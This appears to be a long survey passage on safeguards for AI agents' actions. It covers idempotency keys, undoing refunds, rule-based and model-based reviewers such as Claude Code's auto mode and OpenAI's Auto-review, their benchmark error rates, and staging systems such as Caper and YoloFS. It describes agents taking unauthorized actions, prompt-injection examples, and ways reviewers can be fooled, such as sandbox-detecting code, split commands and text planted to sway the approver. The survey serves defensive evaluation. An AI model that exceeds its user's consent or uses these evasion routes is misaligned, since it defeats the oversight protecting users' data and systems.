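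Recovery often means repeating an action, so idempotence matters most after a failure. Gray required the undo and redo operations in a database to be restartable, so that recovery could crash and start again without applying a change twice. The database can ensure this by giving each record a version number and skipping any change the record already reflects.

An outside service is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent requests a refund and the request times out. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that the request may have failed before execution, may still be running, or may have finished without yet being visible. Retrying completes the refund in the first case but pays the customer twice in the other two.

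Checking the records before retrying does not always prevent a duplicate refund. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by comparing two cases. In one, the refund request is lost. In the other, it is delayed, and the bank executes it after the agent has stopped waiting. Until then, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty records in both cases. An agent that reliably completes the task must resend the lost request, so it also resends the delayed one, and the customer is refunded twice, receiving 60 pounds in total. Waiting before checking works if the delay has a known limit. If the bank executes every request within ten minutes and its records lag by two, the agent can wait twelve minutes and then check. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

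An idempotency key is a unique label attached to a request. The service executes a request with a given key at most once and answers repeats with the original result, so the client can resend a request without knowing whether the first attempt was executed. Li proves that resending with the same key until the service replies produces exactly one effect, even if the network delivered the original request twice. For a batch of payments, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

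The guarantee holds only if the key stays the same when a request is retried, and an agent can break that condition even when the service works correctly. An ordinary program resends its stored request, but an agent may write the request again, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that servers treat the rewritten request as new. When Li offered agents a key on every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had either left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

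Computing the key automatically does not always prevent duplicate actions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a block of time. If the agent retries a refund but changes the note from "duplicate charge" to "charged twice", the software computes a different key and the bank treats the retry as a new refund. The key also changes if the retry falls in the next block of time. A safer design creates the key once from something fixed, such as the number of the disputed payment, saves it before the first attempt, and attaches it to each retry without involving the model.

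Idempotency keys only prevent an action from being repeated. If the agent chooses the wrong customer, even a perfectly managed key will not stop the first payment.

### Undoing the refund batch

Suppose nobody notices the shop's 360 wrong refunds until all 400 refunds and emails have gone out. The shop can fully undo the "refunded" marks in its own database, but to recover the money it has to charge 360 cards again, if its agreement with the customers allows this. If each charge costs 1 pound to process and one in ten fails because the card has expired or the customer objects, the shop recovers 9,720 pounds, loses 1,080 and pays 360 in fees, so the mistake costs it 1,440 pounds.

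The emails cannot be remedied this way. The 360 customers have already read that the shop overcharged them, and the shop can only send a second email saying that it did not.

The shop also has to decide how much to undo. Zhai and colleagues propose rolling back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected instructions, and reversing everything after it. They prove that this is optimal under their assumptions, but only among plans that keep an unbroken run of steps from the beginning. Nine in ten of the shop's refunds are wrong, so in a random order the first conflict almost certainly comes within the first few payments. Following the rule would reverse nearly all of the 40 correct refunds, and the agent would have to issue them again. Because the refunds don't depend on one another, reversing only the 360 wrong ones would take less work.

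### The order of steps

The costs of undoing each step imply an order for the whole task. Suppose step *a* fails with probability *p*ₐ and, once complete, costs *c*ₐ to undo, and likewise for step *b*. Suppose also that the failures are independent, that a failed step has no effect, and that the shop undoes all completed steps when a later one fails. For two neighboring steps, the order matters only when one would succeed and the other would fail. The expected cost of undoing the one that succeeded is:

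```
a before b:  (1 − p_a) · p_b · c_a
b before a:  (1 − p_b) · p_a · c_b
```

Steps that take no effort to undo should therefore go first. A step that nobody can undo has a *c* as large as the harm it would leave behind, so it usually goes last. If two steps have the same *c*, the one more likely to fail should go first.

The difference is large for refunds and emails. Suppose the payment service rejects 5% of batches, the email service fails 1% of the time, undoing the refunds costs 1,440 pounds, and promising refunds that never arrive costs 5,000 pounds in complaints. The expected cost is about 14 pounds if the shop pays first and about 248 pounds if it emails first. In practice the shop would resend a failed email instead of taking the refunds back, which makes paying first even cheaper.

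The shop's agent should therefore query the records, save the list of customers, mark the orders as pending, issue the refunds and send the emails, in that order. Gray's rule for databases, which defers real actions until commit, gives the same order.

The main check belongs just before the first irreversible step. By then the agent has produced the list of 400 names, and the shop can still refuse without much loss because everything so far is reversible. The emails are the shop's first strictly irreversible step, but Zhai and colleagues count a settled payment as irreversible too, and recovering the refunds would cost the shop 1,440 pounds. The shop should therefore run the main check before the refunds, and confirm that the payments went through before sending the emails. The refund step must use the list that the reviewer saw. Once it has run, backing out is expensive, so the remaining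 steps should be ones that the agent can safely retry until they succeed.

Some tasks don't allow this order. A traveler may have to buy a nonrefundable flight before a hotel will confirm a room. Each irreversible step then needs its own check. A step that was reversible when the agent took it can also become irreversible before it is checked, for example if a hotel's free cancellation ends at six and the reviewer looks at the booking at seven.

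### What compensation leaves behind

In a 2006 interview, The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray*, Gray said that decades of work on long transactions had largely confirmed what accountants told database researchers at the start: "You really can't undo the transaction". Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding a new one that offsets it, never by erasing it, so the books record both. After a successful compensation, the shop's customers would likewise see a refund and a new charge on their statements.

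Li counts both how many times an action took place and how many of its effects still stand at the end. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, only one charge stands, but Li records a duplicate because the customer "was still charged". A test that checked only the final balance would miss the duplicate.

Other people's reactions are harder still to reverse. An aborted database transaction causes none, because nobody else saw its changes. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham note that in a saga, others can see partial results before the task is complete. A customer who receives 30 pounds by mistake may spend it before the shop charges the card again. If that charge overdraws the customer's account, the shop's books will balance, but the customer may owe the bank a fee that the shop's compensation does not cover.

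## Benchmark tests of automatic checks on proposed actions

Compensation doesn't repair all the harm from a wrong action, so it matters how many wrong actions a check stops before they run. Developers measure this with benchmarks, sets of test cases with known right answers. Most of the checks they have tested judge an action from text, namely the tool call, the user's request and sometimes the rest of the conversation. The check can be a set of written rules, a model trained to spot dangerous calls, or a general-purpose model acting as a reviewer.

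### Rules over tools and arguments

A rule system compares each tool call with a list of permitted calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built one whose rules name a tool and set conditions on the details of the call. In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list tells the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the rules include this one:

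```
allow  send_slack_msg  if  to = alice
```

One of the emails the agent then reads contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. If the agent obeys and calls the email tool, Progent blocks the call, as it does every call that matches no rule, and returns an error, so the agent can carry on with the summary.

Writing rules by hand for each task would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. A planted instruction could mislead this model too, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each revision allows anything the old rules did not. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add permissions need approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval, and Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9%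 to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which examined Progent before its latest revision, argues that the updates depend on a model correctly filtering out malicious instructions. The solver resolves this problem if whoever approves the wider rules reads them. The paper also points out that rules over tool calls cannot stop an attack that works through the agent's written answer, which is still a gap.

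Both benchmarks consist of attacks, so these figures are little evidence of how the checks handle honest mistakes like the shop's 400 refunds. Progent might well allow those refunds. After the faulty query returned 400 names, the drafting model could narrow the refund rule to exactly those customers, and the solver would accept the change because it only removes permissions.

A rule that a person wrote in advance would do better here. *AgentSpec* (2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent makes a payment (the trigger) above a threshold (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm (the response). With a threshold of 1,500 pounds, this rule would send the shop's 12,000-pound batch to an employee, provided the agent submits the batch as a single call.

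### Guard models

Many policies can't be written as rules about names and amounts. For example, a shop may want to forbid emails that disclose one customer's details to another, which no list of permitted words can capture. A guard model checks a proposed action against such a policy.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) checks a proposed action against rules in several steps. The guard retrieves the rules that apply to the action and the true-or-false statements each rule depends on, such as "this message contains a home address". It looks up how it checked similar actions before and plans how to check this one. Then it uses tools to determine whether each statement is true and applies the rules to the results. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 3,110 cases from agents that use websites.

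A newer guard, TS-Guard, rates each tool call based on the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares it with general-purpose models and other guards on recorded agent runs from three existing benchmarks, and also tests whether working agents connected to it still finish harmless tasks. The test with working agents is more informative because a guard's score on recordings doesn't reflect what the agent does after the guard blocks a call.

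*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a validator that applies fixed rules first, then a trained classifier, and uses a language model only for the remaining cases. Fokou tested it without the agent, submitting 280 attacks directly as tool calls, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. With default settings, the validator blocked 277 of the attacks (98.9%) and none of 50 harmless actions. In its strictest setting, it blocked every attack but also 18 of the harmless actions.

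The default result is weaker evidence of a low false-block rate than it seems. A check that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions would still allow 50 in a row about one time in thirteen, and it would cause about 500 false blocks in 10,000 harmless actions. The test was also not independent, since Fokou designed both it and the validator.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a general-purpose model as the reviewer. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

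Claude Code's auto mode applies allow rules first. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder. The user's own allow rules also apply, except for very broad ones. For example, many users have allowed Claude Code to run any Python script without asking. Auto mode suspends that permission because it would let the commands that can do the most damage run without review.

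Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning and errs toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model receives the same text again with a new final instruction to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so this slower second stage handles only a small share of actions.

Both stages use the same criteria. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs or running code from unknown sources. The reviewer then applies a short list of exceptions and checks what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the call, since the job may belong to someone else. The reviewer should also judge the contents of wrappers, such as a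 script that the agent writes and then runs.

The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's prose or the results of its calls. When Anthropic added those back, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. After repeated blocks, the software prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is available, as in a scheduled run.

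### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together:

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage checks only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot catch any that the filter missed. On the overeager set, it released about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

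The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The way Anthropic collected the cases may matter as much as their number. In each case, an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a model to detect.

The synthetic set is large enough to give a narrow interval, about 4% to 7%, but that interval applies only to leaks generated in the same way. Actual leaks may look different, and generating more cases would not show by how much.

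Most of the misses Anthropic examined were errors about whether the user had consented, as with "clean up the PR". Danger is often clear from the command itself, since overwriting a shared history is destructive whoever asks for it, but consent depends on what the user's words cover. For instance, an earlier approval of a similar action suggests that the user might approve this one. According to Anthropic, the reviewer finds such "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether it covers everything the action affects. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

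The reviewer may have missed fewer of the synthetic leaks because they rarely raise this difficulty. Few users say anything that resembles permission to send passwords to a stranger. By August, Anthropic had redesigned the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user consents. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

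### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of its successful synthetic attacks and held back a separate set. Anthropic then revised the reviewer, mainly by giving it facts about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it has uncommitted changes. These facts come from the software rather than the agent, so they make up for some of the information lost by removing tool results.

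On the attacks Apollo withheld, the revised reviewer caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic infers that the improvement extends to new attacks, and these results support that for attacks of the kind Apollo writes. The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the withheld attacks and those Anthropic had studied, so it partly reflects the studied ones. Anthropic did not report a false-block rate with these miss rates, so stricter blocking could account for part of the improvement.

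### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without review. A separate reviewer agent examines requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look up more information, but rarely does.

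OpenAI and Anthropic thus made opposite choices about tool results. A reviewer that sees them can tell whether the agent found "job abc123" in a query or made it up, but a hostile file can then try to influence the reviewer as well as the agent. (Trajectory Labs, a testing company, later ran the same injection attacks against both products.)

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested OpenAI's reviewer on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases. The injection figure covers running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data, and it drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it classed the harm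 as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of these misses reflect disagreement about which actions belong in the test set.

OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but the two rates can't be soundly compared because OpenAI generated its test cases and Anthropic collected real ones. Even if both had used the same kind of case, the difference could be due to chance, because Anthropic tested only 52 actions, too few to rule out a true miss rate of 9.7%.

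To measure false blocks, OpenAI tested the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Some of the remaining 0.9% may be correct denials, because users sometimes approve requests they shouldn't.

Testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, made a similar objection when auto mode launched in March 2026. Because a model's verdicts can vary from run to run, Willison prefers a sandbox that limits access to files and the network by fixed rules. Willison also noticed that auto mode's exceptions let the agent install packages already on the project's list, so auto mode would not stop an attack through a compromised package. Such an attack, through the software library LiteLLM, had occurred that same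 morning.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 89 coding tasks, with and without typical corporate restrictions on networks, files and administrator rights. Under the strictest restrictions, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible, and the test included no reviewer who could grant an exception.

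### How many blocks are correct

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true number. Auto mode's March error rates then give:

```
dangerous actions blocked:   10 × (1 − 0.17)   ≈   8
harmless actions blocked:    9,990 × 0.004     ≈  40
share of blocks correct:     8 / (8 + 40)      ≈  1 in 6
```

The reviewer wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one, so about 40 of roughly 48 blocks are mistakes. With the filter alone, only about one block in 90 would be correct.

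The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on the assumed number of dangerous actions. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one block in 50 would be correct, and if 100 were, about two in three would be. Uncertainty about the miss rate matters much less. With 10 dangerous actions, the share stays between 15% and 19% for any miss rate from 9% to 30%. A developer who wants fewer false alarms should therefore work on the false-block rate. The miss rate determines how much harm remains, since between one and three of the 10 dangerous actions would get through.

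The false-block rate also depends on which harmless actions a developer counts. In one example from OpenAI's own use of Codex, the reviewer rejected 7 actions, which is 1% of the 720 it reviewed but 0.07% of the 10,000 that the agent took. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) contains 4,000 harmless tool calls from real Claude Code sessions. In auto mode, only 2,110 of these calls, nearly all of them shell commands, would reach a reviewer, because the allow rules pass the rest. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 1% of the calls it reviewed, its false-block rate over the whole collection would be about 0.5%.

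The 4,000 calls come from 61 users, most of them developers building agent tools. The dataset's documentation warns against treating the share of these calls that a check blocks as its false-block rate in ordinary use. The calls are useful for comparing several checks on identical actions. Although the sessions are real, the transcripts contain artifacts. The publisher replaced passwords with visible markers before releasing them, and some monitoring models have reasoned about the markers.

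### Made-up scenarios

Most outsiders lack access to real sessions in which an agent did something dangerous, so they usually write their own scenarios. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how artificial such scenarios look. They cut off real coding sessions partway through and had a model continue them by playing both the user and the tools. The continuation led the agent toward a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file.

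A second model compared these sessions with other real ones and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time and their untouched originals 43%, but scenarios written from scratch only 29%. Artificial scenarios are a problem because capable models may notice they are being tested and behave differently.

Test designers must still choose which scenarios to include, even when all the candidates are realistic. Across three scenarios and three agents, Lim and Neo found the unwanted behavior in 1% to 94% of runs, and the rate depended more on the scenario than on the agent. They tested agents, not validators, but a validator's score depends on the choice of test cases in much the same way.

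### A test of vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the consent problem by giving Claude Code, in auto mode, 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests were exact, such as "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while others were vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, they listed in advance what the agent was allowed to change and placed similar but off-limits targets alongside.

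The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized changes.

The reviewer never saw some of these actions because auto mode treats them as ordinary edits inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes opened jobs.json and deleted the job's entry. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 changes, and 51 of them were unauthorized. In the test, the file stood in for the computing cluster. On many real systems, deleting a line from a project file would not cancel a job, but the gap does affect teams that control live systems through files in the project folder.

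With those edits excluded, the reviewer still missed 64 of 91 unauthorized changes (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Its miss rate was highest in tasks with a single named target (94.4%) and lower in tasks with a broad selection (77.6%). Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer reacts to the size of an operation instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user, although differences between the tasks explain part of the pattern. Without tool results, the reviewer often cannot check ownership.

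As Ji and colleagues stress, these figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic counted overeager actions that arose in ordinary work, while the 128 requests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The results show what happens when consent is hard to judge, but not how often that occurs.

The share of blocks that are correct also depends on the mix of cases. More than half of the attempted changes were unauthorized, so 27 of auto mode's 49 blocks were correct, a far higher share than one in six, even though both error rates were much higher than in Anthropic's tests.

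Auto mode barely changed the final outcomes. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with it and 38 without it. Ji and colleagues ran each task only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Their follow-up, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), extends the approach to 69 kinds of task but tests the agents, not the reviewer.

### A comparison on 682 coding tasks

In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues compared several checks using SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil an ordinary request causes damage, such as leaking a password. Each system used the same model as its agent and ran each of 682 tasks once.

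| Check | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| TS-Guard (guard model) | 18.8% | 44.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (guard model) | 18.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guard model) | 16.0% | 52.1% |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |

TS-Guard prevented hardly any harm and kept the agent from completing many tasks. Auto mode did best, with about a quarter less harm than no check. That comparison is imperfect because auto mode ran inside Claude Code, while the agent without a check ran in other software. Auto mode's reviewer was also an OpenAI model instead of Claude. Wu and colleagues are independent of Anthropic, but they were testing their own competing design, which runs each command in a copy before approving it.

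One paper argues that automatic checks on proposed actions fail because they have too little information, and that making them stricter would not help. It tests this with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. TS-Guard blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and in the same share of the safe ones. Auto mode blocked few commands in either group, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any check.

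One example is the command "make clean && make", which clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only files that the build can recreate, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A reviewer given only the request and the command has the same text in both cases, so a stricter reviewer would block the harmless build along with the destructive one.

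## Tests of running an action in a copy before approving it

The command "make clean && make" could delete old build files or the source code, depending on the project, so a check needs information about what the command does there. That information could come from a model's prediction, a preview from the tool itself, or a real run whose effects the system can still discard. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that uses a real run, and compared it with text-only checks, predictions and an earlier staging system.

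### Predictions and previews

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools. If the agent asks to transfer money, the model writes the reply that a bank's software might return, and no money moves. ToolEmu's purpose was to find weaknesses in agents, not to approve their actions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu uses harmless instructions that leave out something important, and that the model can invent circumstances that make a mistake more likely. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covered 311 tools, and an evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in real sandboxes. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it found as real risks. The method has a more basic weakness when used to approve actions.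 The model only predicts what a tool will do, so it can miss a deletion hidden in the tool.

A dry run is a preview that the tool provides. For example, "make -n" prints the commands that "make" would run, without running them. This would reveal a deletion written directly in the build file, but if the build file calls a script, the preview shows only the call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a label for tools with irreversible or wide effects, such as publishing content to all of a company's stores, and requires a preview before any of them runs. Such previews can be wrong, because the tool's author may have made a mistake or may be the attacker.

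Developers can also try a change in a separate test environment. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes a system that tests changes to cloud servers first in a program that imitates the cloud provider, then in temporary accounts. A change has real effects in the temporary accounts, but it has to run again in production, where the data and settings may differ.

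### Staging file changes with YoloFS

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied users' reports of damaged files and then designed YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. The agent works as though the changes had been made, but the originals stay untouched until the user commits the changes. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. Because reading a secret can't be undone, YoloFS can also pause and ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

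Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of these, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes in these three projects, but the test did not measure whether users would.

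On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%). With YoloFS, it interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, mostly because it could work freely inside the project folder, where every change was reversible.

### How Caper works

In YoloFS, the agent that proposed a command also makes the first judgment of its effects. Caper gives that judgment to a separate model and asks for it before the agent continues. It handles each shell command in five steps:

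1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the sandbox that holds the agent's files and programs.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off. A tracing program records which files the command opens or changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. Caper holds back the command's output.
3. It condenses the trace into a short report. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that usually contain passwords. For small text files it includes the changed lines. Where data might leak, it also lists what the same program had read beforehand.
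4. A language model, the approver, receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows it, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The command runs only once, so the effects the approver reviews are the ones the user gets. A trial run in a test environment can't guarantee this, because the command has to run again after approval and may have different effects.

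In one recorded case, an agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. Caper's report showed that the script had read a password file and tried to contact three outside servers, and the approver blocked it. In another case, the user asked for a database migration with "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

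### Results on SABER

Wu and colleagues compared the text-only checks on *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 716 coding tasks in three groups. In the first group, the projects contain planted instructions. In the second, they offer a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the third, notes or settings in the project show that the user's request is unsafe there. Fixed rules look for harmful commands and changes, and a language model looks for harm the rules miss.

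On the 682 tasks that need only shell commands, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems and 19.7% with no check. These rates cover only the tasks that received a verdict for every system. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer inside Claude Code and the models stayed the same, the harm rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. This gain is smaller, but the comparison is fairer because both checks ran in the same software.

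Wu and colleagues also changed SABER's scoring after finding errors in it. For example, the original rules sometimes counted writing a script to a file as running it. Caper also did best under the original rules, with 9.0% against 16.0% to 23.4% (lower is better). This matters because developers who rescore a test of their own product could favor it without meaning to.

The agent completed fewer tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no check (57.4%). It declined or paused to ask the user in 19.1% of tasks with Caper, up from 9.1% without it. Some of those refusals were correct, since SABER includes requests an agent should not carry out as written. It is unclear how many were unnecessary, because SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks to calculate a false-block rate from. Caper blocked 23.7% of the commands it reviewed in SABER.

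Absolute rates of harm depend heavily on the test setup. With no check, Wu and colleagues found harm in 52.7% of runs by the model DeepSeek-V3.2, while the figures Hu and colleagues published for the same model give a rate of about 69%. The two teams used different software, scoring and selections of tasks.

### Why harmless twins matter

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, builds on the hidden-damage projects from the YoloFS tests. It contains the 102 dangerous tasks on which TS-Guard and auto mode blocked few harmful commands, and pairs each with a harmless version that differs only in the tool's code. The harmful code is in a readable script, a build file that calls a script, a chain of scripts, or a compiled program whose source is missing.

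The twins prevent a check from getting a perfect score by blocking every project script, because that strategy produces a false block in every pair.

Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. It also blocked one of the 102 twins (1.0%), a sample small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the six other systems. The guard model TS-Guard had the highest rate, above the 71.6% with no check at all. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands but rarely the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

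With YoloFS, 36 of the 102 tasks (35.3%) ended in harm. The agent reversed some changes in 66 tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Wu and colleagues scored the files as they stood before the user's review, so the user would still have had a chance to reject the damage. Their version of YoloFS also never paused to ask about sensitive files, which may help explain why it did no better than an unchecked agent on SABER, where harm includes leaked passwords.

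Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond Approved Actions* with 38 pairs of business tasks. The two tasks in each pair looked the same beforehand, but only one had a hidden effect. Judging from what was visible beforehand, GPT-5.6 Sol allowed eight of the 38 pairs and withheld the other 30, which prevented 30 hidden effects but also stopped 30 harmless tasks. With the same information, any reviewer that allows *x* of the harmless tasks can prevent at most 38 − *x* of the hidden effects. Comparing the actual effects with the approved ones told the two tasks apart in all 38 pairs.

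### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues also varied what the approver received, to test whether a good prediction could replace a real run. A model made the prediction by reading the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep.

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
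| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented slightly more harm than observation did, a difference of only about four tasks, but observation led to far fewer false blocks. With predictions, the approver blocked every twin that used a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins that used a plain script, even though the model could read all the code. Wu and colleagues suggest that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, and since no method can predict what every script will do, some of that uncertainty is unavoidable.

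The quality of the approver still matters. When Wu and colleagues showed a weaker approver model the observed effects of commands, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report of effects apparently made the model allow more commands, including some it should have blocked.

A report of an action's effects also cannot show whether the user wanted them. In SABER's data-destruction tasks, 14.3% of Caper's runs ended in harm, against 13.0% for auto mode, a difference of about one task. A deletion is easy to observe, so many of these failures may come from misjudging whether the user had asked for it. This problem mostly doesn't arise in YoloFS-Ext, because the damaged file is never part of the request. An approver that saw the command and its observed effects, but not the user's request, let harm through in 1.0% of YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked no twins.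 In ordinary work, that approver could not tell a requested deletion from an accidental one.

### Commands that need the network

Caper turns the network off because restoring a snapshot cannot recall a message that has left the container. A command that downloads a software package therefore fails unless the developer makes an exception. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved package sites, since the downloads stay inside the container. They suggest sending other traffic to a recording proxy, a program that logs each request and returns a placeholder reply. SABER simulates its network services, so the results do not show how well Caper would work with real ones.

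*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds each outgoing request at a proxy while the command waits. The system applies fixed rules to everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request. A forwarded request gets a real reply, so the command can continue normally, but Tether cannot undo the request. If a command uploads a file and breaks a rule ten seconds later, Tether can discard the command's file changes but not the upload.

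Tether also cannot follow data inside a database, or trace a background program after the main command ends. A developer who wants to close those gaps has to block such operations altogether. Tether's traces also show that a program opened a file, but not what it did with the contents. A search through every file on the computer, for example, counts as reading every password file, and Tether may then block harmless actions that follow.

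### Delayed harm and code that detects the copy

A command can do its damage later, for example by adding code that runs the next time someone installs the project. Caper's report would show the new file, and its approver has instructions to look for delayed behavior. But the approver still has to predict what the code will do by reading it, which running the command was supposed to make unnecessary.

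Malicious code might also detect the tracing program or the missing network and do nothing harmful. Because Caper keeps the run it observed, such code does no harm in that run, but it could if someone later runs the approved project without Caper. An attacker could also split a harmful change across several harmless-looking commands, or put text in a file so that it appears in the report and influences the approver. Wu and colleagues point out that neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways, so the 7.8% applies to tools that hide their harm from the user but not from Caper.

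Running a command before approval also makes the container more important. Caper relies on it to confine malicious programs that a text-only check could block without starting them. Code that escaped through a flaw in the operating system could do harm before the approver received a report. Wu and colleagues assume that code cannot escape the container, and Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the operating system's core.

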